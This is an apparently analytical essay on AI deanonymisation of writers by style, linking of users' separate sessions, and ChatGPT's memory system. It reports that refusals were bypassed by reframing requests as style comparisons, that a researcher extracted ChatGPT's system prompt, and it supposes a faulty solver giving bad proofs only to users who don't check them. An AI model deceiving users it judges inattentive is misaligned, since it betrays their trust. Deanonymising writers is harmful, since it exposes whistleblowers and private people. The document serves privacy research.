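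One reader of Piper's article suggested that her earlier tests had leaked into the training data. The reader thought that because she had often asked models to guess authors, the model might have learned that people who ask this question tend to be Kelsey Piper. This could have helped the model identify her, and nothing she did rules it out, but it doesn't explain why the model named Järviniemi and Stevens when they asked much the same question.

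When another reader tried to repeat her result, Opus 4.7 at first guessed Alexander and Yglesias. He noticed that most of the wrong names came from a list of favourite writers in his saved preferences. After he deleted the list, the model consistently answered "Kelsey Piper". In this case, the stored preferences had made the model worse at naming the writer.

Later, users who tried Claude Opus 4.8 reported that it refused more often and named the wrong person for texts that Opus 4.7 had attributed correctly. A refusal does not show that the weights have lost the information. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, refused open requests to unmask an author but often complied when asked to compare an article's style with that of known authors.

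### A larger test

Desai and colleagues tested the claim in November 2026 on 18,677 texts that the models could not have memorised with an author's name. The texts were either private or newer than most of the models. The models saw one text at a time and had no web access, list of possible authors or samples of anyone's writing. Of the texts, 15,136 were anonymous reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. The organisers never made the reviews or the reviewers' names public. Only one member of the team, who had been a programme chair of the conference, handled the reviews.

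The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, named the reviewer in 55.4% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 48.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 37.7%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in 22.3% and the openly released DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 5.4%. A random guess from the full list of reviewers would be right about once in 3,342 tries, and the models did not have the list. Zhang and Zhang had much weaker results with GPT-4.1, which listed 20 possible authors for each of 1,000 news articles and included the right one in 1.2% of cases, even with web search. Their system picked out the right author for 7.8% of the articles when it had a database of authors' earlier articles, and for none without it. That database was stored state, so a memory limit could have excluded it, but the newer models carry comparable knowledge in their weights.

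The results also ease part of the worry about false names. Fable 5.2 was right on 27% of the recent public texts, but on the quarter of texts where it stated a confidence of at least 25%, 87% of its answers were correct. Only 0.3% of its answers gave a wrong name with a confidence of 80% or more. The figure for DeepSeek's model was 5.1%, so this reliability varies between models.

The risk varies widely between writers. Researchers who review for a large conference publish papers online under their own names. On the discussion site Reddit, Fable 5.2 named the account behind 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts in that forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by people with none. It named the writers of half the stories by people with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a site for readers, and 4% of those by people without a profile there. The same model also identified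 longer texts more often, naming the writers of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Messages to chatbots are usually far shorter. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) examines two collections of conversations, in which the median conversation contained 45 and 58 words from the user, respectively.

The six groups of texts contain no mathematics, so the Finnish proof remains the nearest evidence for a solver. New research papers on language processing offer some help because they are also technical. Desai and colleagues took 34 that seemed free of AI-written text and gave Opus 5.5 different amounts of each. With five keywords, its guesses about who works on the topic included an author for 12% of the papers. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%, and from the full text the model named an author of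 76%. Much of the identifying information was therefore in the subject and the approach, which rewriting the prose would not remove.

Refusals depended heavily on how the model was accessed. Fable 5.2 gave no answer on 14 of 1,258 Reddit comments through the API, and on 323 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Training or instructing a model to refuse may protect a whistleblower from a casual snoop, but it doesn't address Kumar and Garrabrant's worry, which is about the information a system has when it shapes its answer, whether or not it names anyone.

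### What the weights hold about a writer

Desai and colleagues could not inspect the companies' training data, so they asked each model to rate its familiarity with each name from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0 and correctly named the writer of about 76% of the reviews by those it rated 3. They also counted how often each reviewer's name occurs near the name of a major machine learning conference in a large public collection of training text. This count predicted success less well than the ratings did (correlation 0.31), but better than publication or citation counts.

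More reasoning helps a model use knowledge that is only weakly stored in its weights. For 19 Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar, its success rate rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 44% at the highest. For very familiar accounts, it was near 90% at every setting. A company that tests its solver at a low setting may wrongly conclude that the weights contain no information about a person whom the solver can identify with more reasoning.

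The models can also use this knowledge to imitate a writer. Given only an account's name and forum, Opus 5.5 wrote comments in the user's style, then tried to name the author of each comment without being told where it came from. Of 166 accounts that it knew well and had recognised from real comments, it identified 74 from at least one imitation. This shows that the weights can hold a usable description of how one individual writes, though human readers might not be fooled, since the judge was the same model.

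A model's explanation of how it identified a writer may not identify the clues it used. Piper found that Claude's reasons were often nonsense, such as a claim that effective altruists famously love the film she had reviewed. In the larger test, a second model with web search found external support for 95.9% of the factual claims it checked in the models' explanations, but a claim about a writer can be true without being what led the model to the name.

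### Facts about a writer without a name

A model can also learn a lot about people whose writing it has never seen. Suppose a user asks the solver what percentage increase it is if the rent rises from 1,450 to 1,520 francs, explaining that "my AHV starts next year". AHV is the German name for the Swiss state pension, which people normally draw from 65. The user is therefore about 64, probably lives in German-speaking Switzerland and, judging by the rent, is not rich. Roughly 75,000 people that age live there, so age and location supply about 17 of the 33 bits. That isn't enough to name the user, but the solver could still use these facts to decide how to present its answer.

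Robin Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models can infer facts such as a writer's age, location and income from ordinary comments that don't state them. Later researchers have called this *attribute inference* and looked for defences. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the ability to the models' reasoning rather than to memorised text about the writer. A developer can't easily remove it, because weakening a model's reasoning also makes the model less useful.

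Their defence changes the text before its writer posts it. One model finds and rewrites the words that most reveal the attribute, and the method then adds a short string that pushes an attacking model to refuse. On openly released models, this cut the accuracy of the guesses from around 50% to below 5%. The 50% is an average over different kinds of facts, and it would be no better than chance for a question with two equally likely answers but far above chance for a person's city. Finding the string requires access to the model's internal probabilities, so they could use only the rewriting for commercial models.

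### What each measure would have changed

Every run in the tests by Piper, Järviniemi, and Desai and colleagues was a fresh episode without notes from earlier ones, so the memory limit was in effect zero bits. A reset before a run would have changed nothing. The model produced the name from *w* and *x*, and earlier sessions added nothing to the answer.

A ban on training with user data would not have helped either, because the texts that connect a style to a name are columns, forum posts and books on the public web, not deployment data. The ban also wouldn't cover the test texts once their writers publish them. Piper printed several of her private passages in her article and Järviniemi printed his proof, so the next model may learn both from the web with the names attached.

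Users can disguise their writing, with limited success. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to hide the author's style while keeping the meaning. Opus 5.5's success at naming the author fell from 16.8% to 10.4% on the Reddit comments and from about 41% to 15% on a set of private reviews. On research papers it fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%. Deleting old posts has no effect on a model that has already trained on them.

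Leaving people out of the training data would prevent a model from naming them, because it would have no one to match a message to. The evidence for this is indirect, since none of these studies compared otherwise identical models trained with and without personal writing, but success fell to nearly zero wherever a model had no knowledge of the writer. Deleting names would not be enough, because the Reddit accounts had only pseudonyms. The developer would have to remove the writing that shows how a particular person expresses herself, or at least every label that links her texts to one another.

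Drexler's metered lessons would do this for a narrow solver, with a tradeoff that is easier to accept in mathematics than elsewhere. Theorems carry their discoverers' names and competitions publish lists of winners, but a solver can do without both. It would also have to stay off the web, because a search could return information about the same people.

Even then, a solver that can read Finnish can tell from the proof that the writer probably comes from Finland, and it may recognise the training behind the method. These clues no longer lead to Järviniemi's name in the weights, but they may still single him out among the solver's 4,000 users. Perhaps three of them write in Finnish, and anyone with the operator's list could find the author by checking those accounts. Pham and colleagues left the few conversations in other languages out of their tests on programmers' chats because the language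 alone would have revealed who wrote them.

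## Linking one person's separate sessions: chess games and pseudonymous accounts

Ten messages from one user reveal more about her than one message does, but only to someone who can tell that the same person sent them all. Suppose the French student mentions in three separate sessions that she grew up in Brittany, that she rows and that she has a twin, and that each fact is true of one in 32 of the solver's 4,000 users (the figures are invented). Each fact alone gives 5 bits of information and leaves about 125 possible authors. If the facts are independent, someone who knows that one person sent all three messages has 15 bits and will probably find only one user who fits.

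A fact that a writer mentions only once can't show that two messages have the same author. Something has to recur in both, such as a habit of reversing brackets or a way of setting out a proof. Chess is a clean way to measure how much recurs, because a list of moves contains no words.

### Recognising chess players

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, tried to identify online players from their moves alone. The work dates from 2021, and later methods do better. Their program works in three steps:

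1. It takes each move as two pictures of the board, one from before the move and one from after. A neural network, a program whose weights come from training, condenses them into 320 numbers.
2. A transformer, the type of network that language models also use, combines the player's moves in one game into a *game vector* of 512 numbers.
3. The average of a player's game vectors is the *player vector*.

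The training data were 63.7 million games by 16,181 amateurs on Lichess, a free chess site. Training moved each game's vector closer to the average vector of the same player's other games and further from other players' averages. The technique comes from software that recognises speakers by their voices.

In the main test, the program had 100 games by each of 2,844 candidates. It then received 100 different games by one unnamed player and picked the candidate with the most similar player vector. It was right 98% of the time, but this figure overstates its ability, because many players memorise a few openings and repeat them. A simple comparison of the first five moves identified the right player 93% of the time. The researchers therefore ran most of their tests on the moves after the opening.

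| Candidates | Part of each game | Players correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| 2,844 | whole game | 97.9% |
| 400 | after the opening | 95.3% |
| 2,844 | after the opening | 86.0% |
| 9,465 | after the opening | 73.7% |
| 41,184 | after the opening | 54.0% |

When the simple comparison had to use five moves from after the opening, it identified only 24% of the 2,844 candidates. Differences in skill don't explain the program's success either, since it still identified 92.5% of 522 players with nearly equal ratings.

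Accuracy rose steeply with the first few games and began to level off at about 50 games on each side of the comparison. This follows from a simplified model in which each game vector equals the player's typical vector plus a random deviation of size *σ*. The average of *n* games then deviates from the typical vector by about *σ*/√*n*, which is 0.32*σ* for 10 games, 0.14*σ* for 50 and 0.10*σ* for 100. Games 51 to 100 therefore help much less than the first 10. More games make the estimate of a player's style more precise, but they can't separate two people who play alike.

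The program recognised players whose games were not in the training data as well as those whose games were, with 86.0% and 85.3% correct respectively. The weights encoded the ways in which chess players differ, and 100 games labelled with a player's name supplied the information about that person. Leaving one player's games out of training therefore does not protect her from being recognised if the program trained on thousands of other people's games. At four bytes per number, a player vector takes 2 kilobytes, so vectors for 4,000 users would fit into 8 megabytes. A memory limit that allows a catalogue of a thousand designs would have room for all of them.

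The program identified only 31% of high-ranked players among 2,157 candidates, probably because it had trained on much weaker players. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also found that changing openings partly disguises a player. When they split individual players' games as White by whether the player had opened with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn, the averages for the two sets were as far apart as those of different people. They warn that the method could link a player's secret account to her main one, and a player who wants to prevent this could use different openings on each.

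*Mixture of Masters* (2026), a paper about chess models that imitate grandmasters, still treats this method as the main reference for identifying players from their moves. In *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025), Omi, Caccia and colleagues identified the same 400 players from 100 games with 99.8% accuracy, compared with 99.5% for the 2021 program. Their model has a large part that all players share and a "style vector" of 256 numbers for each player. After training on the games of 47,864 people, it picked the right one of them from 100 further games 94.4% of the time. For people outside its training data, it was right 87.6% of the time among 10,000 candidates. These tests seem to have used whole games, so the fair comparison is with the earlier 98%, not the 86%.

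Thirty games were enough to identify players with 98.8% accuracy among 400 candidates. The researchers also divided the games of 50 players into parts that covered many dates, opponents and playing sessions. Style vectors from two parts of one player's games were far more alike than vectors from different players, so the model had learned more than a player's mood on one evening. The method also identified 86.7% of players among 2,000 candidates in Rocket League, a video game in which cars play football.

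Their model can also use a player's style to predict moves. With the right style vector, it correctly predicted 59.0% of players' moves on average, against 54.4% without one. The gain is modest, but a designer of an ignorant solver would want to avoid this kind of knowledge, because it helps the model anticipate what one particular person will do.

### Matching pseudonymous accounts

People who write under a pseudonym leave much richer clues than chess players, but until recently a person had to read everything to use them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues automated the reading in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). They first asked an AI agent with web search to name 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. All of them had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew the right answers. A language model summarised each user's posts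 and removed names, web addresses and account handles, and the agent worked from the summary.

The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 and gave a wrong name for 25. Its *recall*, the share of people it correctly identified, was 67%, and its *precision*, the share of its answers that were right, was 90%. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

Because a web search is hard to analyse, the researchers also built a system that compares two fixed collections of profiles. It has four stages:

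1. **Extract.** A language model reads a person's posts and lists what might identify them, such as a city, a profession or an unusual hobby.
2. **Search.** Software turns each list into a vector, so that similar descriptions have similar vectors, and finds the candidates closest to the person in question. This is much like the comparison of player vectors in chess.
3. **Reason.** A language model compares the closest candidates in detail and picks the most likely one or, in some versions, none.
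4. **Calibrate.** The system gives each proposed match a confidence score and discards those below a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer wrong matches but also misses more of the right ones.

In the larger matching test, the system searched for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the threshold set for 99% precision, it matched about 445 people correctly, a recall of 45.1%, and made four or five wrong matches. The search stage alone had a recall of 4.4% at the same precision, so most of the gain came from the reasoning. For comparison, the researchers adapted a method that Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov used in 2008 to match anonymous Netflix ratings with public film reviews. Its recall was 0.1%.

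Adding more candidates protected people's identities less than one might expect. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to roughly 45% with a million candidates, but this is only a rough estimate because it extends a straight line far beyond the data.

Another of their tests comes closest to linking one user's separate sessions. They took 5,000 Reddit users who had each written at least 200 comments over three years or more, and split each person's comments into an earlier and a later part. They discarded a year of comments in between so that the two parts would not discuss the same news or house move. The system had to match each earlier part to its later part among 10,000 candidates, half of whom were other people added to make the task harder.

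The correct match was among the 15 closest candidates for about 80% of people, and a model chose one of the 15. To calibrate, the researchers ranked all the proposed matches through a 15-round tournament, in which a smaller model judged which of two matches was more plausible. Recall was 67.3% at 90% precision and 38.4% at 99%. A method that compared only the forums people had posted in had recall of 0.4% and 0.2% at the same precision levels.

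The clues that remained useful across the gap were mostly stable facts about a person's life. In the extraction stage, the model was instructed to look for traits that would still be true in a different year, such as a home town or a pet, and to skip temporary ones, such as looking for a job. Someone using a solver may reveal such facts less often than someone chatting on Reddit, but a year between two visits doesn't by itself prevent whoever holds both records from linking them.

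Accounts are easier to link when a person has written more. In one test, the researchers matched people's comments in a general film forum to their comments in smaller ones, using only their opinions about films. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for people who had discussed one film in both places, 8.4% for two to four films, 23.2% for five to nine and 48.1% for ten or more. Unlike in the chess results, recall did not level off, probably because each new film adds a clue, whereas a hundredth chess game mostly repeats the style of the earlier ones.

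### How far the results carry over

Lermen and colleagues warn that recall, the share of people identified, is probably higher in their samples than it would be for ordinary accounts. People who linked to their LinkedIn profile from their Hacker News page were not trying to hide, and removing the link leaves their careless remarks in place. The two halves of a Reddit history are also more alike than a person's official account and a secret one would be. The researchers therefore focus on results with high precision, arguing that the rate of wrong guesses should be about the same for ordinary accounts even if recall is lower.

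This argument leaves out something that their own formula makes clear. Precision also depends on *π*, the share of the people being searched for who are among the candidates at all:

precision = *π* × *TPR* / (*π* × *TPR* + *π* × *FMR* + (1 − *π*) × *FPIR*).

Here *TPR* is the recall, *FMR* is the share of people present among the candidates whom the system matches to somebody else, and *FPIR* is the share of absent people for whom it proposes any match. Suppose, for illustration, that these are 50%, 1% and 1%. If everyone is present, precision is 0.50 / 0.51, or 98%. If only one person in a hundred is present, precision falls to 0.005 / 0.015, or 33%, even though the error rates are the same. An attacker can compensate with a stricter threshold. The researchers estimate that a version without the tournament would still find 9% of the people present at 90% precision, even if only one in 10,000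 were present.

A stranger who finds an anonymous post doesn't know whether its author is in any given collection. The solver's operator knows that anyone who sent a message is one of its 4,000 users, so for the operator *π* is 1.

The results may also partly reflect memorisation, since the models had probably seen Hacker News and Reddit during training. But letting the model reason for longer raised recall in the LinkedIn test from 36.0% to 45.1% at 99% precision, which suggests that memorisation isn't the whole explanation.

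The researchers also ran one small test on transcripts that someone else had redacted to hide the speakers' identities. Anthropic had published these partly redacted transcripts of interviews in which an AI asked 125 scientists about their work. The agent examined 33 scientists who described past research and proposed names for 11. The researchers judged nine of the names correct, but they had no list of true names to check against.

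### Conversations with AI systems

Messages to an AI system are shorter and more practical than forum posts, so they might be harder to link. Pham and colleagues tested this with two collections of real conversations, one of general chats with OpenAI's models and the other of programmers working with coding agents. They imagined a user who once wrote to an AI company under her own account and now uses a service that forwards her messages without her name or internet address. The company tries to recognise her in the new messages using her old conversations. They treated the most recent quarter of each collection as the anonymous messages.

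Software turned each conversation into a vector and compared it with earlier conversations. At a setting that wrongly matched no more than 10% of people the company had never seen, it recognised 50 to 75% of the programmers and up to 10% of the general users in at least one conversation. Random guessing recognised at most 5% of the programmers and 1% of the general users. The programmer result comes from only about 30 people, who may be easier to recognise because they return to the same project. The researchers had removed file paths, web addresses, usernames and the names of code repositories, but the remaining text could still show what a project was about.

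More history did not always help, because old conversations were less useful than recent ones and a longer record contained more people to confuse with the right one. In the chess result, accuracy rose and then levelled off, but that test used a fixed list of candidates, which a growing service doesn't have.

Rewriting the messages to remove personal details and quirks of style barely reduced the success rate, partly because a user counted as recognised if the company linked any one of her conversations. The rewriting therefore had to prevent a link in every conversation. If each conversation has an independent 3% chance of being linked, the chance of at least one link over 27 conversations, the average per person in the programming collection, is 1 − 0.97²⁷, or 56%. If rewriting cut the risk per conversation to 2%, the chance would still be 42%.

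The researchers also tried to group conversations by author without any names to compare them with. They scored each conversation from 0 to 1, combining the share of its group that came from the same author with the share of that author's conversations that were in the group. The software scored about 0.45 to 0.6 for the programmers and 0.4 to 0.5 for the general users, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for simple baselines such as random groups.

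These groups contain many errors, partly because there are so many possible pairs. If each of the solver's 4,000 users sends ten messages, the 40,000 messages form about 800 million pairs, and only 180,000 of these have the same author. A method that wrongly joins one unrelated pair in 10,000 would create about 80,000 false links. Sorting the solver's logs this way would give a rough picture of many users and a good one of a few.

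*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,916 ChatGPT sessions from an internal group, with no record of who had written which. A model selected 30 conversations with private content, and an agent with web access received them together, with identifying details masked. The agent correctly named one member of the group by combining clues from different sessions, though no clue identified anyone on its own. The group had at most 12 members, so the researchers could confirm the name, but one success in so small a group is little evidence of how often this would work.

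### Who can join the sessions

A solver with no stored state cannot make any of these links, because it has no earlier session to compare. The operator can make them for as long as it keeps the logs, usually just by matching account names. Removing the names makes linking harder but not impossible. *AgentDoxx* (2026) describes removing explicit identifiers as standard practice when researchers release large collections of text, yet linking still succeeded after that step in the Hacker News, Reddit and programming tests. Anyone who obtains a copy of the logs can try to link sessions in the same way.

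The models that do the linking don't need a memory either. In the four-stage system, one call to a language model could summarise a person's posts and a separate call could compare two summaries, with an ordinary database storing the summaries between calls. An operator could similarly give its own stateless solver a batch of old conversations and ask which have the same author. Each episode would start from the same saved state, and the knowledge would accumulate in the operator's files.

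Information from a user's earlier sessions affects the solver's later answers only if it is brought back in some way. The operator could put a profile of the user into the input, let the solver search the logs, or train the next version on them. The chess model of Omi and colleagues is an extreme example of training on logs. It learned a separate set of numbers for every player in the logs and could then recognise those players in new games. That training relied on account names to show which games belonged together. An operator that has removed the names could first group the conversations by inferred author and train on those groups, but any grouping errors would carry over. Ordinary training on unsorted text doesn't create a separate set of numbers for each user, and none of these experiments measured how well a model trained that way would recognise a returning user.

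## ChatGPT's memory of past conversations

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant, was originally stateless, so each conversation started from only the model's weights and what the user typed. The one exception was *custom instructions*, a text that the user wrote about herself and that went into every chat. A student who explained her notation in one chat had to explain it again in the next, unless she had put it in her custom instructions. Many people believed that ChatGPT remembered them anyway. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) mentions an article he had written a year earlier to correct this belief. By 2025, the belief had become true for paying users.

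### From a list of notes to a running summary

OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of ChatGPT users in February 2024. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details itself. In one of the company's examples, a parent mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a jellyfish in a party hat for the child's birthday card. The feature launched in April 2024. By September, it had reached free accounts, and ChatGPT displayed a notice whenever it changed a saved memory.

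These *saved memories* were short, dated lines. ChatGPT wrote or changed them only during a conversation, so they could go out of date between visits. For example, someone who asked for dinner tips in Singapore might still get Singapore restaurants after flying home. On 10 April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a paying user's past chats as well. In this method, which the company calls *dreaming*, a background process goes through the chat history and writes a description of the user. Free users got a lighter version in June 2025 that covered recent conversations. In January 2026, an update for paying users made ChatGPT better at recalling details from old chats, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal*.

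The present system dates from June 2026. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that the background process now also updates old information, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. OpenAI first offered the system to paying users in the United States, and Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion* reports that OpenAI has since extended it to more countries and plans. Users can switch back to the old list of notes if their account offers the choice.

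By late 2026, OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* listed past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. The page gives no storage limit for what ChatGPT can draw on from past chats, so it gives no value for *M*, the maximum number of bits of influence from earlier sessions, for this part of the memory.

### How a past chat reaches the next one

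Suppose the French student uses ChatGPT and mentions in a question about open intervals that she grew up in Brittany. The remark can reach a later chat in these steps:

1. During the conversation, the model may call a small program named *bio*, which adds a line such as "User grew up in Brittany" to her saved memories. She may have asked for this, or the model may do it without a request.
2. Later, the background process may read the whole chat and add to its description of her, without notes from her or the model.
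3. OpenAI's servers keep the notes and the description with her account.
4. When she starts a new chat, the software adds text from this store to the *system prompt*, the instructions that the model receives before her first message.
5. The model processes this text along with her question. Its weights are the same as before.

The knowledge therefore moves from the stored state *s* into the input *x*, and the model itself does not have to learn anything.

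The security researcher Johann Rehberger worked out much of this in May 2025 by asking ChatGPT to print its system prompt. *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, on his blog Embrace The Red, lists six sections on the user: saved notes, preferred styles of answer, past topics, personal facts, recent conversations and technical data about the account. The section on recent conversations covered about 40 chats and included all his messages but none of ChatGPT's replies. When he asked about one-off conversations from a year earlier, ChatGPT had no information about them, so it was apparently not searching his full history.

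Willison obtained a similar printout of his own profile. It gave his location as Half Moon Bay, California, and described his work on databases, his cooking and his fondness for pelicans. It rated 30 of his last 121 messages as good interactions and 9 as bad. It also listed him as active on 8 of the last 7 days.

The model can invent parts of these printouts. Rehberger's printout described three "memory-wipe events" that had never happened. But he checked his findings on two accounts, and Willison recognised most of the details in his own profile, so the general picture is probably right for 2025. The newer system seems more selective. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT searches a user's history for relevant context when this is likely to improve the answer, not for every response.

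Other companies' assistants retrieve past conversations in different ways. When Willison examined Anthropic's Claude later in 2025, it retrieved old chats through *tool calls*, requests to a search program that appear on the user's screen. He preferred this because he could see when earlier text entered the conversation. Google's Gemini uses past conversations and, for some features, information from Gmail, Google Photos and Google Search, according to Exame's *A nova fronteira da IA não é responder perguntas* (2026). Google also lets users import memories from rival assistants, and a user who later wants those memories erased has to delete them from both services.

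### Deleting notes, switching memory off and temporary chats

ChatGPT stores its notes separately from the chats they came from, so deleting one can leave the other in place. The help page lists the following effects.

| What the user does | What goes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a chat | the conversation | any saved note that ChatGPT made from it |
| Deletes a saved note | the note, though OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days | mentions of the same fact in past chats |
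| Selects "Don't mention this again" | nothing, but ChatGPT should refer to the fact less | the fact and its source |
| Stops ChatGPT from referring to chat history | information drawn from past chats, within 30 days | the chats and the saved notes |
| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | the remembered information shown in the summary | past chats |

If the student turns memory off and later turns it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats still in her history. To remove the information about Brittany completely, the student has to delete the note, the chat in which she mentioned Brittany, and every file or connected email that contains the information. In 2025, Willison found that archiving a conversation kept it out of future chats. The current help page lists archived chats among the places where users have to delete information, so archiving no longer seems to be a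 safe way to keep a conversation out.

Temporary chats come closer to a reset. When OpenAI introduced them in 2024, they did not use memory at all. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the user now chooses before her first message between an *unpersonalized* chat, which ignores her notes and custom instructions, and a *personalized* one, which can read them. ChatGPT does not create new notes from either, and OpenAI does not train on either while it remains temporary. If she saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one, and ChatGPT may then use it for memory. Otherwise OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

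Even an unpersonalized temporary chat may not be completely stateless. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced updates that help ChatGPT notice signs of danger that emerge over time. According to both help pages, ChatGPT may use limited information from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations, even if the user has turned memory off. There are good reasons to do this for someone in distress, but it means none of these settings gives a user the zero-bit memory Drexler had in mind.

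### The notes of 80 users

Users can see their own notes, but outsiders rarely can. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied these notes in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, using data that 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly from Europe and the United States, requested under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and gave to the researchers. The GDPR lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds on them. Sixty-five of the users had saved notes, with 2,050 entries in total, or about 32 each.

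84 entries, or 4%, followed a message asking ChatGPT to remember, save or forget something. ChatGPT made the other 96% without a request. The researchers identified requests by searching for trigger words such as "remember" and "note that", so they would have missed requests phrased differently. Their examples are all English, and if the search didn't cover other languages, it also missed requests in German or Italian. But even if it missed half of all requests, more than 90% of the entries would still be unrequested. This doesn't fit well with *Dreaming*, in which OpenAI later described saved memories as dependent on strong cues such as an instruction to remember.

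Many of the entries were personal:

- 28% contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, such as a name or details of someone's economic situation.
- 7% contained data from the GDPR's *special categories*, which include health, religion and ethnic origin. More than half of the participants had at least one such entry, and 35% had one about their health.
- 52% described the user's mind. Most of these concerned desires, and others recorded intentions, emotions or beliefs. One entry noted that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family.

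In 2024, OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT away from noting sensitive information, such as health details, unless a user asked it to. About 144 of the 2,050 entries (7 per cent) concerned sensitive information. Even if all 84 requests had been for these entries, ChatGPT would have written about 60 of them without a request.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted the entries, and the researchers checked samples by hand. They agreed with it on 93% of the psychological labels on average, but on only 74% of the labels for personal data. The 52% figure is therefore more reliable than the 7% figure, which is only a rough estimate of how common sensitive entries are because errors in the personal data labels could change it a great deal.

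Most entries reflected what people had written. GPT-4o compared the notes with the users' past messages and rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased and another 14% as reasonable inferences. The remaining 9% had weak support or none, although some may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana, which is plausible but not certain. Heute's *So findest du heraus, was ChatGPT über dich weiß* gives similar examples for the newer system. ChatGPT may record someone who spends a week looking up repair instructions as a handyman, or someone who searches for places near a holiday destination as living there.

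The study covers only saved notes, not the descriptions that the background process writes, which draw on much more material. The conversations that led to the 2,050 notes contained 22,971 user messages, only 9% of which triggered a note. But when Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o look for personal details in all the messages and rewrite them, it rewrote at least 12,784, or 56%. A system that can use every past chat therefore has access to many personal details that ChatGPT did not save as notes.

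### Better answers and different answers

Memory saves people from repeating themselves, which can matter for complicated tasks. In an example from OpenAI, a diver asks what she needs to buy for automatic flash exposure in underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general list and leaves her to check which parts are compatible. With memory, it has details of her camera, its waterproof housing and her two types of flash. It recommends a particular trigger and warns that no single trigger is likely to work with both flashes.

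OpenAI has also tested how well ChatGPT uses what it has stored. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that between the 2025 and 2026 systems, the score for recalling facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, and the score for following preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. On questions whose correct answer changes over time, the score rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. These are the company's own tests, and they compare versions of the memory with one another, so they don't show how much users gain over having no memory.

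Memory can also change answers in ways that users don't want. When Willison asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume, ChatGPT added a sign reading "Half Moon Bay". When he asked why, it said he had mentioned the town before. He also had to repeat an experiment on whether a model could work out where a photograph was taken, because the model already had his home town from memory. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a reporter who asked ChatGPT for a portrait based on its memories and got one with a wedding ring, although the reporter was no longer married.

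The anecdotes above only show that a user's profile can affect ChatGPT's answers to unrelated questions. None of the evidence above shows that memory makes ChatGPT more inclined to agree with its users. Dash and colleagues list *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, among the risks of personalised conversation, but they did not measure it. A direct test would give a model the same mistaken claim with and without the user's profile and count how often the model accepts it.

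The contents of the profiles still give some reason for concern. Willison's included the observation that he "frequently cross-validates information" and tends to ask for recalculations. This helps an assistant, which can give him its sources at once. It is also a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense, because it describes how one person checks the system's work. If a mathematics solver kept such notes, they would show which of its 4,000 users read a proof to the end. A faulty solver that had learned to pass off bad proofs could then give them only to users who don't read that far.

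### How few words identify a user

One response is to cap the length of the notes. But a few words are enough to identify someone. The entry in Rehberger's profile with the name of his blog would lead anyone with a search engine to him. People without a public blog need only slightly longer notes. Suppose the solver keeps this one on the French student:

*Female, born 12 March 2004, La Rochelle*

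La Rochelle has about 80,000 inhabitants, so the note fits only one or two people. Its seven words and 39 characters take up 312 bits at 8 bits per character, but supply only about 32 bits of identifying information. A cap of 1,000 bits per user would make most assistants' memories nearly useless, yet it would still leave room for three such notes.

A much smaller cap can guarantee more. Suppose a stranger gets hold of one user's notes without the account name and tries to work out which of the 4,000 users they describe. If the notes fit into *M* bits, they can take at most 2^*M* different forms. The stranger can do no better than name one user for each form, so at most 2^*M* users can be identified correctly. With *M* = 5, this is 32 people, or 0.8% of the users. With *M* = 12, the limit is high enough to include all 4,000. Safe caps are thus shorter than two characters of ordinary text,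 and they don't protect everyone equally. Even with a single bit, the solver could identify the French student by writing 1 for that student and 0 for everybody else.

In a product like ChatGPT, the notes are stored in the user's account, so the company doesn't need them to identify her. The cap therefore limits only how much the notes add to the account record, and a single bit can record whether she checks long calculations.

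### Restricting what the notes may contain

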